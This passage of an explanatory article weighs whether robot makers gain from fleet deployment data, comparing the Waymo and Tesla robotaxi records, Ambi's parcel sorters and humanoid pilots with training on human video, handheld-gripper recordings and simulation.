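Paxton makes an exception for homes. Haoru Xue went further in *Haoru's Robotics Blog* in December 2025, arguing that home-robot startups will win by scaling up data collection from the robots they deploy, as Tesla did with its driving software.

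Home chores also come in long sequences, where failures add up even when each step is reliable, so the nut station's success rate would be poor in a home. Xiaomi is piloting a robot in its Youth Apartments that works across three rooms for more than 30 minutes at a time, on more than 50 different tasks. A robot that succeeded at each task 98 percent of the time would finish only 36 percent of 50-task runs without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per task, it would finish 95 percent without a mistake.

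New situations are useful only if the robot can partly handle them. On the podcast Automated, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence borrows the term "zone of proximal development" from child psychology, where it means the things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Grannen and colleagues chose their library robot's task for a similar reason. Reading large signs would have taught the model little, while handling foreign newspapers would have required so much human labelling and help that the loop would no longer have run by itself. Homes contain tasks at every level of difficulty, and 1X and other makers have to steer their robots towards those in the middle.

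A fleet can also get variety from the differences between workplaces, even if the work in each one is repetitive. *ARMADA* (2025) ran a towel-folding policy on three robots in different scenes for 20 minutes, retrained it on the results, and repeated this twice. The resulting policy adapted faster to a scene it hadn't seen than a policy that had practised in only one of the three scenes. Variety may not fully explain the difference, because if the single-scene policy practised on one robot, it also had only a third as much data.

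This reply depends on how the maker sells its robots. Robots at unusual sites provide more useful data than robots at copies of one workstation, like AgiBot's, but customers with unusual sites cost more to serve. A company that wants to deploy quickly will probably choose the copies, and its fleet will then grow much faster than the variety in its data.

Paxton hopes the world's robots will together do enough interesting things, and share enough of the data, to make up for how little each deployment adds. But data from different robots takes work to combine. Liu Dong, who runs XYZ Embodied AI, told Gasgoo that the company once tried training on more than 200,000 pieces of data from over 20 brands of robot and got an unusable "mess". It had to build its own platform to convert the camera views and joint readings into one format. Even robots of the same model can differ noticeably between production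 batches, which is a particular worry for makers that save money on parts.

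## What large fleets have shown: cars, parcel sorters and humanoids

A carmaker can combine data more easily, because every car of one model has the same controls and nearly the same cameras. Cars are the only machines that have tested the flywheel argument at full scale. Tesla has sold millions of cars and trains its driving software on recordings from them. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, owns only a few thousand robotaxis. Waymo still removed the human driver before Tesla did, which suggests that the number of machines did not decide which company learned faster.

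### When the person could leave the car

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The car steers and brakes by itself, relying on cameras alone. The owner watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong, as the person supervising a robot does in HG-DAgger. Customers had driven more than six billion miles this way by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

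Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, and they use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance. This makes each car expensive, and for years Waymo also paid safety drivers to sit behind the wheel. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. In 2020, after about 20 million miles, Waymo opened a service to the public with nobody in the driver's seat.

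Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor. Its count of miles driven without a monitor begins on 22 January 2026, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that collect data | about 4,000, all its own | millions of customers' cars and over 1,300 robotaxis |
| Sensors | cameras, lidar, radar | cameras |
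| Autonomous miles before the person left | about 20 million | over 6 billion, supervised by customers |
| First public service without a person in charge on board | 2020 | 2026 |
| Driverless miles so far | 271.3 million by June 2026 | up to 10 million by December 2026 |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million, average for April to June 2026 | 558,000, best week up to 18 October 2026 |

*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, compared with a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo in the spring. Musk then declared that the race "was never a real contest", but nationally Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla. Tesla hasn't said whether its total of 10 million miles includes those driven with a monitor.

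Tesla's driverless mileage is growing quickly, though. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September. That first million took a little over seven months, while Waymo announced its first million in February 2023, more than two years after it opened its driverless service to the public.

By mid-November Tesla had also registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321. More than half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet.

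Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas in October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), while a 2026 quarterly update from Tesla lists seven. Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them with $5 billion of debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its cars now average nearly 1,000 driverless miles a week each, so 20,000 of them would log about a billion miles a year at that rate.

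### How safely each one drives

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of street, a reduction of 82 percent. This is the company's own analysis, but it draws on crash reports that American regulators require. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for crashes that people never report to the police, but the reduction would still be large without it.

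Tesla's record is too short for a comparison like this. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, cited "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 driverless miles (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, a person would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in four. The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to tell whether Tesla's software is safer than an average driver.

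In an earlier count that is less favorable to Tesla, Fortune (2026) found 14 crashes in the company's first 800,000 or so robotaxi miles in Austin, or about 17.5 per million miles. The monitors were still in the cars for nearly all of those miles. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles for its California fleet in the third quarter of 2026, under a rule that counts any contact, however minor. The cities and reporting rules differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

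### What two companies can show

The strongest lesson is that driving more miles did not get Tesla to driverless cars before Waymo. Tesla's customers had supervised six billion miles, roughly 300 times as many as Waymo had driven when it removed the driver, and Tesla's robotaxis still had monitors in them. Tesla removed the driver more than five years after Waymo did. At 30 miles an hour, six billion miles is 200 million hours of driving, twice Yao Maoqing's 100 million hours for robots.

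Much of this data was never used for training. At the video rate used earlier for robots, eight cameras would produce 14 gigabytes an hour, or almost three billion gigabytes over the six billion miles, so Tesla's engineers collect only selected clips. Most miles are also uneventful. The returned share *r* and the informative share *i* in the yield formula are therefore both very small for a fleet of this kind. Tesla also replaced its software and in-car computers several times along the way, and the current system didn't need every one of those miles.

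The miles driven by Tesla's customers may have helped its software work in more places. A Tesla owner can switch on the supervised software on almost any American road, while Waymo prepares each city before it opens. If Tesla now expands to dozens of cities faster than Waymo did, its customers' data would be a plausible reason. But Tesla also started later, with better computers and with regulators who had already seen robotaxis work, and most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which impose fewer restrictions.

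The comparison is weaker evidence about sensors. Tesla has shown that a car can carry passengers without lidar, radar or detailed maps, at least in the places where it operates, and Elluswamy argues that this proves the experts who insisted on them wrong. It will take tens of millions more miles to find out whether such a car can match Waymo's injury rate. Xu and colleagues' simulated peg task at least supports the idea behind Waymo's use of more sensors, since removing one camera limited performance in a way that more demonstrations couldn't overcome.

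With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate the causes. Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps, software, starting date and choice of cities, and they may also differ in how much risk they accept before they remove the human driver. Waymo also drove billions of miles in simulation, so its 20 million real miles understate its experience. The record rules out the simplest version of the flywheel argument, in which the company with the most machines wins, but it doesn't show how much a mile of customer data helped.

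### How much driving data helps

Waymo has measured this on its own data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. The model takes in the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights over the past five seconds, but not camera images. It predicts how the car and the road users around it will move over the next 11 seconds.

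The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on seven different computing budgets. For each budget they looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest prediction error. The best error at each budget followed

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_{\infty}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation, *a* and *b* are fitted constants (*b* is negative, so the error falls as *C* grows) and $L_\infty$ is a floor. Some of the floor is probably unavoidable, because two drivers at the same junction can do different things. The researchers suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simple input also contribute.

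Data and computing have to grow together. With ten times the computation, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used 2.8 times as much data, so doubling the data required almost five times the computation. A company that collects recordings faster than it can train on them will waste some of them. Compared with a language model trained with the same amount of computation, though, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller and needed far more examples. The team thinks one reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to cover the unusual cases.

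Waymo also put the models in control of a simulated car. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds, and a model failed if it caused a collision or travelled much further, or much less far, than the human driver had. Failures fell as the models and their data grew, but the improvement then began to level off. Prediction error and simulated driving improved together, unlike in some of the robot studies described earlier. This is probably because Lin and colleagues found their mismatch when comparing two ways of adapting a network, whereas Waymo kept the design fixed and changed only its scale.

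In a smaller study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that learned by imitation reached a plateau much sooner, improving little after about 20,000 driving scenes. By comparison, Waymo's dataset contains 59.8 million half-minute segments. The point at which extra data stops helping appears to depend on the model and the test, so a plateau in one experiment is poor evidence of a limit for the whole field.

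Waymo's study used only miles driven by safety drivers and excluded those driven by the software to keep data quality high. It is good evidence that more human demonstrations improve driving in simulation, but it doesn't show whether a deployed fleet's recordings do too, which matters a great deal for the flywheel.

The study tested a nearly free source of data, the other vehicles on the road. The team trained models without the Waymo car's own movements and then asked them to predict those movements. Ten miles of observing other road users improved the predictions as much as two or three miles of a safety driver's demonstrations. A humanoid in a warehouse could likewise record the people working around it, although it would need to learn hand movements instead of a path along a road. Waymo's own cars recorded all of the observed driving, so the ratio might be worse for recordings from other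 equipment.

Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars in the state stopped for help from a remote worker 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. The fleet is therefore large enough to avoid the shortage of failures that slows down a single robot workstation.

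The cars made 4.9 of these stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, even though they drove 18 percent further in the third. Collisions fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles. Better software could explain the drop, but so could changes in where the cars drove. Nearly half the third-quarter miles were driven without a passenger, and the fleet was gradually returning to freeways after a pause of more than two months.

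### A car is useful before it can drive itself

Tesla could collect six billion miles because its customers wanted cars anyway. When an owner drives, the car can record a demonstration, including the steering and pedal movements, on the same hardware that will later drive itself. When the owner turns on the software, the car records the software's driving and the owner's corrections. Tesla doesn't pay for the driver's time in either case. At the $25 an hour used earlier for an operator, 200 million hours of supervision would have cost $5 billion.

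Owners have little reason to operate a humanoid that has no skills. Washing the dishes by hand is quicker than steering a $20,000 robot around the kitchen with a headset, so nobody buys one for that. Controlling a humanoid remotely benefits the operator only where being there in person is dangerous or impractical, as in bomb disposal or inside a damaged nuclear plant, and those jobs are few. Everywhere else, the maker has to pay operators. In the cost formula for an hour of data, the price of the machine *P* and the wage *w* are both zero for Tesla, because its customers buy the cars and drive them. A humanoid maker that sells its robots removes *P* but still has to pay *w*.

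Driving is also easier to learn from recordings than manipulation is. A car has two main controls, steering and speed, and its aim is to avoid touching anything. Roads have markings, signs and rules that other drivers mostly follow. A two-armed robot has at least 18 values to control and has to touch objects to do its work. If driving took billions of customer miles with cheap sensors, or millions of miles with expensive sensors and maps, humanoids will probably need a lot of data too.

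A driving error can kill somebody, so Waymo and Tesla couldn't remove the human supervisor until failures were extremely rare. A humanoid that drops a towel can pick it up again, so a maker could let a light, slow household model work alone at a success rate far too low for a car, as long as it can't fall on a child or set fire to the kitchen. This would start the cycle of deployment and data collection earlier, if customers put up with the failures.

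### Ambi Robotics

Parcel sorting is the best example of a robot that was useful before it had a large dataset. Ambi Robotics, founded in 2018, makes machines that pick parcels out of a pile with suction cups and put each one in the right container. It trained its first robots in simulation. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) credits their success to a mixture of learned models and conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a collision-free path for the arm. He has been told that Waymo also combines the two. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he knows the company well but has a financial interest in this argument.

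Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, or about 200,000 hours, which works out to about 500 parcels an hour. Goldberg says the robots drop a parcel a few times an hour and a person then helps. Three drops in 500 parcels would be a success rate of 99.4 percent, well within the range Paxton considers necessary for paid work.

The fleet that did this was small, and its machines were more specialised than a cheap humanoid. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that Ambi had installed just over 80 machines by January 2025. Each had therefore worked about 2,500 hours on average. If each of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 recorded for ten hours, they would produce more data than Ambi's machines did in four years, but little of it would come from paid work.

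Ambi built a model called PRIME-1 from these recordings. In pretraining, the model learns to reconstruct one camera's view of a scene from another camera's view, which needs no labels and teaches it about the shape and depth of parcel piles. Ambi pretrained it on 20 million images, which the company counts as 20,000 hours of operation, and then fine-tuned it for two jobs.

PRIME-1's error in estimating how far away each point in the scene is was 19 percent lower than that of the model then running on Ambi's machines. Its error in predicting how likely a suction grasp at a particular spot is to succeed was 16 percent lower. When the team pretrained on public image collections instead of Ambi's own, the error in estimating distance rose by 23 percent. The public collections are much smaller, so their size, their unfamiliar contents or both could have caused the difference.

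These results show that a fleet's recordings can improve a model that already works well, which few other companies have demonstrated. But the team measured errors on stored images and did not report how many parcels were dropped before and after. A 16 percent lower prediction error may not mean 16 percent fewer drops. PRIME-1's gains, like those of Stanford's library robot, are in visual perception, and a parcel sorter needs only a simple movement once it has found a good place to grip.

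The error in estimating distance was still falling at the largest amount of data the team tried. Ambi had used only about a tenth of its recordings because training on more would have cost too much, so another hundred machines wouldn't have improved PRIME-1 at that point. As in Waymo's study, the amount of computing limited how much data was useful.

Ambi's next product tests whether experience of one job helps with another. AmbiStack, which Ambi Robotics (2025) introduced in January 2025, stacks mixed boxes on pallets or inside walled containers without knowing their sizes in advance. Goldberg calls this very different from sorting. Placing a box so that the stack stays up is a new problem, but finding the box and gripping it with suction cups is the same as in sorting, and PRIME-1 has already been trained to do that.

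In February 2026 Ambi Robotics (2026) reported 250,000 hours and 150 million parcels, and said that AmbiStack, its stacking robot, had reached the market three times faster than the original sorter. Second products usually arrive faster, and Ambi already had engineers who had built one product, a proven design for the moving frame that carries the gripper, and customers to try the new robot. A direct test would train the stacking robot with and without the sorting data and compare how many boxes each version drops. Ambi's announcements include no such comparison, so they make it plausible that the sorting data helped but don't measure its effect.

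### Humanoids at work

Humanoids now run much better than they handle objects. Gasgoo reports that a robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and that the crowds at a trade conference the same month gathered around robots sorting parcels and tightening screws. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the conference that a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT is at least two or three years away and could take ten.

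Humanoids still have a short record of paid work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its second-generation robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, running for over 1,250 hours across 11 months. The same month, Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, announced that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. The table compares these totals with those of the older fleets, converting miles to hours at 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's scaling study.

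| Fleet | Work logged | Up to | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | 271.3 million driverless miles | June 2026 | 22 million |
| Tesla's robotaxis | 10 million miles | December 2026 | 800,000 |
| Ambi's parcel machines | 150 million parcels | February 2026 | 250,000 |
| Figure's robots at BMW | 90,000 parts | November 2025 | 1,250 |
| Agility's Digit in Georgia | 100,000 totes | November 2025 | – |

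Both humanoid totals are a year old, and Figure has since built hundreds of newer robots. Even if its robots' working hours have grown a hundredfold, they would be only half of Ambi's.

As with its newer fleet, Figure learned mainly about hardware at BMW. The forearm broke more often than any other part, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. Figure and Agility reported their totals without comparing the same model trained with and without recordings from the customer's site, so the totals aren't evidence that deployment data improves the model, which is the most important step of the flywheel.

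Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has no customers yet to learn from. The company has removed the production lines for two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus, and expected to start producing it there by the end of 2026.

AgiBot's researchers ran their experiments with corrections on shelves and tea sets they had set up for the purpose. Testing the company's forecast of a flywheel in 2026 would require different evidence, such as success rates at new customers' sites before and after a model trains on recordings from existing customers' sites.

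### Robots in homes

Few humanoids work in homes yet. 1X's NEO still relies on remote operators, and Weave, a California startup, has remote workers correct its stationary laundry-folding robot when a fold goes wrong.

Weave's approach resembles Ambi's. Its robot does one chore and stays in one place, so it can be useful with far less skill than a humanoid needs. It will learn a lot about shirts because every customer's laundry is different, but it will learn nothing about dishes. NEO should record a wider range of chores, but at a higher cost per hour because its operators do more of the work.

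For either robot, the most informative number would be the minutes of human help per hour of chores, tracked monthly. If that number falls while the robots do the same variety of work, the data is probably improving the model. Sales figures and videos of a robot folding a shirt can't show this. Outsiders know how often Waymo's cars need help because California makes the company report it. No regulator requires the same of household robot makers, so customers and investors have to rely on what each maker chooses to publish.

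## Getting training data without robots

Companies can get recordings of household chores without putting robots in homes. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free, Understanding AI reported. Its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. If people can record what robots need to learn, the flywheel argument's conclusion could be wrong even if all six of its premises are true, because the argument also assumes that deploying robots is the best way to get the data.

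### What people can record

The best-known handheld gripper is UMI, the Universal Manipulation Interface, which researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute introduced in 2024. A person squeezes a trigger to close its fingers. A wide-angle camera on the gripper films the fingers and whatever they touch, and software calculates the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors. The robot later uses the same fingers and the same kind of camera, so its camera images look much like the training data. In one test the UMI team recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours, about one every 31 seconds.

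Some companies give workers gloves or exoskeletons instead. These force the wearer to move the way a robot would and can measure more about each movement than a camera can. Generalist AI records people with its own cheap wearable devices and has shipped thousands of robot hands to new regions to capture activities missing from its data.

The fastest way to collect demonstrations is to record people working with their bare hands. In EgoMimic, a 2024 project in which people wore camera glasses, an hour of recording yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperating a robot. The task was simple, and the gap would probably shrink on a job where the person also has to stop and think.

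Egocentric video is fast to collect, but a camera on somebody's head doesn't measure grip force and often can't see the fingers behind the object they are holding. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more egocentric video improved a model's predictions of wrist movement more than its predictions of finger movement. Handheld grippers record exactly how far the gripper's fingers are open, but people work more slowly and clumsily with them. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined 15,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers with 11,000 of egocentric video, 11,000 of general video and 10,000 of robot recordings. For the same amount of training, mixing egocentric video with gripper recordings made the model better at controlling a robot in unfamiliar conditions.

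### Turning a hand into a gripper

Before a video of hands can teach a robot to move, somebody has to add the missing movements. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, explain one way of doing this. Software estimates where each wrist is and which way it points, which takes seven numbers. An eighth number says how far open the hand is:

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

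Here *d* is the distance between the tips of the thumb and forefinger, and the software limits *g* to the range from 0 to 1. If *d* is 1 centimetre for a closed hand and 11 for an open one, a hand with its fingertips 6 centimetres apart counts as half open. The data omits the other three fingers, which is fine for a robot with a two-fingered gripper but a real loss for one with a full hand.

Much of the work is cleaning the data. Ma and colleagues started with 104,000 hours from five collections, mostly internet video, and threw out more than half because the hands were out of view, the estimated path jumped or nothing was happening. The collections also recorded the wrist's direction differently, so the same turn of the hand could produce different numbers. In a test with 1,000 hours of video, converting everything to one convention raised the robot's success rate from 43.2 to 52.2 percent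 in scenes with new backgrounds.

Hand tracking goes wrong when a hand is partly hidden or the head turns quickly. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), at a JD.com laboratory, tried to do without it in *LAPT-Scale*. They trained one network to compress the difference between two successive video frames into a short list of numbers, and a second to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and that list. The list is far too short to hold a picture, so it mainly encodes what moved. These numbers, called latent actions, serve as the movement labels for pretraining. Motors can't execute them, so the policy next trained on 250 hours of recordings from the target robot to learn real commands.

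The team varied only the human video and tested the policies on three tasks with an AgiBot robot. With no human video, the policy succeeded 55 percent of the time. With latent actions, it reached 63.3 percent after 1,000 hours, 80 percent after 3,000 and 85 percent after 5,000. Labels from hand tracking also helped at first, and success rose between 1,000 and 3,000 hours, but at 5,000 hours it fell to 55 percent, the same as with no human video. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the difference between 80 and 85 percent could be chance, but the difference between 55 and 85 is too large for that.

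The researchers blame tracking errors, which add up as the dataset grows. Ma and colleagues also used tracked hands, but they kept seeing gains up to 50,000 hours, perhaps because they filtered their data strictly.

Video without movement labels works less well. When Ma and colleagues pretrained a model only to predict what came next in 1,000 hours of video, it succeeded about 13 percent of the time in scenes with new backgrounds. Adding movement labels to half of that video raised the success rate to 34.8 percent. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that 15,000 hours of unlabeled video did help as an extra first stage of training. A company therefore can't assume that all the video it has will be useful for training.

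### Human video and unfamiliar rooms

Ma and colleagues ran the most complete test of how much robots can learn from video of people working. They trained versions of a world-action model, which predicts upcoming video and the movements that go with it, on between 100 and 50,000 hours of this video. They then trained every version on the same simulated robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 tabletop tasks, all recorded in one plain scene.

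In that scene, human video made almost no difference. The model succeeded 87.9 percent of the time without it and between 87.4 and 89.0 percent with it. Elsewhere the effect was large:

| Hours of human video | New backgrounds and table surfaces | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

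Success in new conditions rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the hours:

$$S = a + b \log_{10} H$$

*S* is the success rate in percent, *H* is the hours of human video, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Between 100 and 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase in video raised the success rate by about nine percentage points with new backgrounds and eight with everything changed. At that rate, reaching 90 percent with everything changed would take more than 40 billion hours. No company would try to reach that level with video alone, since it could record some of the robot's demonstrations in cluttered, badly lit rooms.

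Pretraining on the 50,000 hours of human video also raised a physical two-armed robot's average success rate from 57.5 to 87.5 percent. The tasks were stacking cups, folding towels, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk, with 50 demonstrations of each. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and the lighting, the robot succeeded once in 40 attempts without the pretraining and 27 times with it.

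This counts against the flywheel argument. A fleet spread over thousands of homes is supposed to teach robots to cope with unfamiliar rooms, but this model learned much of that skill from people.

An hour of human video even helped more in pretraining than an hour of robot data, once there were at least 500 hours of each. Models pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video beat models pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data in all three test conditions. *HumanScale* (2026) had already found the same for prediction error on real robot recordings. The likely reason is that the human video was more varied, since the robot recordings came mostly from AgiBot's collection and ABC-130K, in which robots do a limited set of things. Ma and colleagues also used only the head camera's view, so the robot data lost its wrist-camera views. More varied robot recordings, such as the six collections that Zhou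 and colleagues pooled, might have done better.

They also tested variety separately, starting with two 100-hour sets, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and expanding both into the same 5,000-hour collection. Performance improved more when they started from the narrow set, which the paper presents as a steeper scaling curve. Since both sets ended as the same data, the steeper curve mostly means that the narrow set started lower. According to the fitted lines, the extra tasks added about eight points at 100 hours in scenes with new backgrounds.

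Other groups report the same general trend. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real-robot tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours, while the robot data and the number of training steps stayed the same.

### From 100,000 to a million hours

Companies have gone further than universities. Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, pretrained its latest model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person video and no robot recordings (Dyna Robotics, 2026). It could have used recordings from the robots it already has working in hotels, restaurants and laundromats.

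Dyna said in its press release that more pretraining raised success on high-precision manufacturing from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. That range comes from a single task, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue's newsletter on Dyna's technical report. Across 14 tasks, with the same robot training each time, the average score was 20 percent after pretraining on 1,000 hours of video, 28 on 10,000, 45 on 100,000 and 53 on a million.

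One task improved much more abruptly than the average suggests. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining data, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million. AgiBot's robots similarly learned to straighten objects only with the largest amount of data. If many useful skills appear this late, a company that stops collecting at 100,000 hours will wrongly conclude that data from people can't teach them.

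Dyna also compared DYNA-2 with its previous model at a customer's site that neither model had trained on. The previous model's work met the customer's quality standard 46 percent of the time, and DYNA-2's met it 87 percent of the time. DYNA-2 also has a different design, so the improvement can't be credited to the video alone.

Xiaomi collected training data with handheld grippers, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports how much the data helped a robot in rooms it had never been in. Without pretraining on movements, the robot completed 26 percent of its attempts at four chores, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. Pretraining on 2,500 hours of gripper recordings raised this to 53 percent, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75 percent. Doubling the recordings from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points. The company has since trained on more than 100,000 hours. Software labelled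 all of them in about two weeks with descriptions of what changed in the scene, which would have been impractical by hand.

Generalist's GEN-1 also learned mainly from people. Its pretraining data consists of over half a million hours of people wearing the company's devices, with no robot recordings. The 270,000 hours of pretraining data for GEN-0, whose scaling curves first showed that this much data helps, also included no robot recordings.

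GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. Generalist charted three of them:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist's newer model also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. In one run the robot packed 1,800 blocks without help, which implies a failure rate below 0.2 percent by the rule of three. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but by the same rule that implies only a failure rate below about 3.5 percent, assuming Generalist didn't pick its best streak.

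Generalist chose the tasks and says others it tried did not reach 99 percent. Besides different data, GEN-1 also had more computing power than GEN-0, a new way of choosing movements as it works, and reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. The column without pretraining is better evidence that human data helps, because that model had the same design as GEN-0 and failed most of the time.

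Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a large fleet can produce reliable robots. The study that used 96 robots to pack phones into boxes reached 98.3 percent. Its task took two to three minutes and GEN-1's took 15 seconds, so the two aren't equivalent, but GEN-1's one hour on a robot is a very small fraction of what that fleet recorded.

### What an hour costs without a robot

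The earlier formula for the cost of an hour of data works for any recording device. The table again leaves out upkeep. It assumes that half of the paid time is usable, which is close to the share of raw video that Ma and colleagues kept, and that each device lasts one year, or 2,000 usable hours. The gripper's price is a guess. For the head camera, topicqueue mentions an open design with parts that cost under $200.

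| Recorded with | Equipment | Pay for recording | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | $16,000 | $25 an hour | $52.67 |
| Handheld gripper | $500 | $25 an hour | $50.25 |
| Head camera | $200 | $25 an hour | $50.10 |
| Head camera, worn during a paid job | $200 | $2 an hour extra | $4.10 |

Replacing the robot with a gripper saves less than 5 percent, because most of the cost is still wages.

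Recording people directly is cheaper partly because they get more done in an hour with their bare hands than by teleoperating a robot. At the collection rates reported in EgoMimic, and assuming the same share of usable time, one demonstration costs about 39 cents by teleoperation and under 4 cents with a head camera. People who already stack shelves or wash dishes for a living can also wear the camera while their employer pays their wages. Teleoperation can't be funded this way because the robot works too slowly for its output to cover the operator's pay. Tesla similarly gets driving data from its customers without paying them, but a head camera costs $200, far less than a car.

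Portability may matter more than either, given how much Lin and colleagues' bottle policy improved with data from new places. A gripper is easier to take to new places because it fits in a backpack, while a robot needs a van.

JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, plans to collect data this way on a scale nobody has tried. In March 2026 it announced that more than 100,000 of its employees and up to 500,000 other people would take part, and that it aimed to collect five million hours of video within a year and ten million within two (Yicai, 2026). *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026), a company statement from August, repeats the ten-million-hour target but again allows two years, which seems to extend the deadline by five months.

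The target of ten million hours is more realistic than it sounds, since it comes to about 17 hours for each of 600,000 people. A centre in Suqian can hold nearly 10,000 people at once, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*. If it were full and everyone worked 2,000 hours a year, with half of that time usable, it would produce ten million hours in a year. But mock rooms in Suqian would give far less variety than JD's warehouses, shops and delivery rounds. Ten million hours is about 1,100 years of recording, which would cut Goldberg's ratio of 100,000 to 1 to less than 100 to 1. JD offered only 2,000 annotated hours when it opened a marketplace for such data in April.

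The marketplace also weakens the case for selling robots at a loss. Anyone can buy video from JD, so the video gives no robot maker a lead over another.

### Simulation

A simulator can generate training data without a robot or a person. It works very well for teaching robots to walk by trial and error. Understanding AI describes a model from Skild that had the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice and could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

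Trial and error works when some of the early tries succeed by luck. A robot that moves at random will sometimes stay upright for a second, and the software can reward that, but it will almost never drive in a nail. When researchers tried trial and error with a simulated hammer in 2017, rewarding only the finished job taught the robot nothing. Rewarding each stage, such as touching the hammer and then lifting it, took 50 hours of training and produced an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned the task in about six hours, with better technique. Simulation can therefore reduce the human recordings needed to a small number, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

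The other difficulty is simulating physics accurately. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried to overcome it by training on varied simulations. Its software generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments, an average of less than four minutes in each, and also varied the cameras. A real robot trained on these recordings could do several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out tasks with tight insertions, cloth, food or liquids because simulators don't yet handle them well enough.

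In a comparison of three physics engines summarised by topicqueue, the largest errors came in simulating sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects, as in hammering a nail, folding a shirt and kneading dough. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the Ai2 project, and Skild's Deepak Pathak both expect more variety to close the gap, but most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less hopeful. For now, simulation can replace fleet data for training legs, but it can do so for hands only on easier jobs.

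### What still takes a robot

All of these projects also used recordings from robots. The table compares how much of each kind of data they used, or will use in JD's case.

| Project | Hours recorded by people | Hours recorded on robots |
|---|---|---|
| LAPT-Scale | 5,100 | 250, plus demonstrations of each task |
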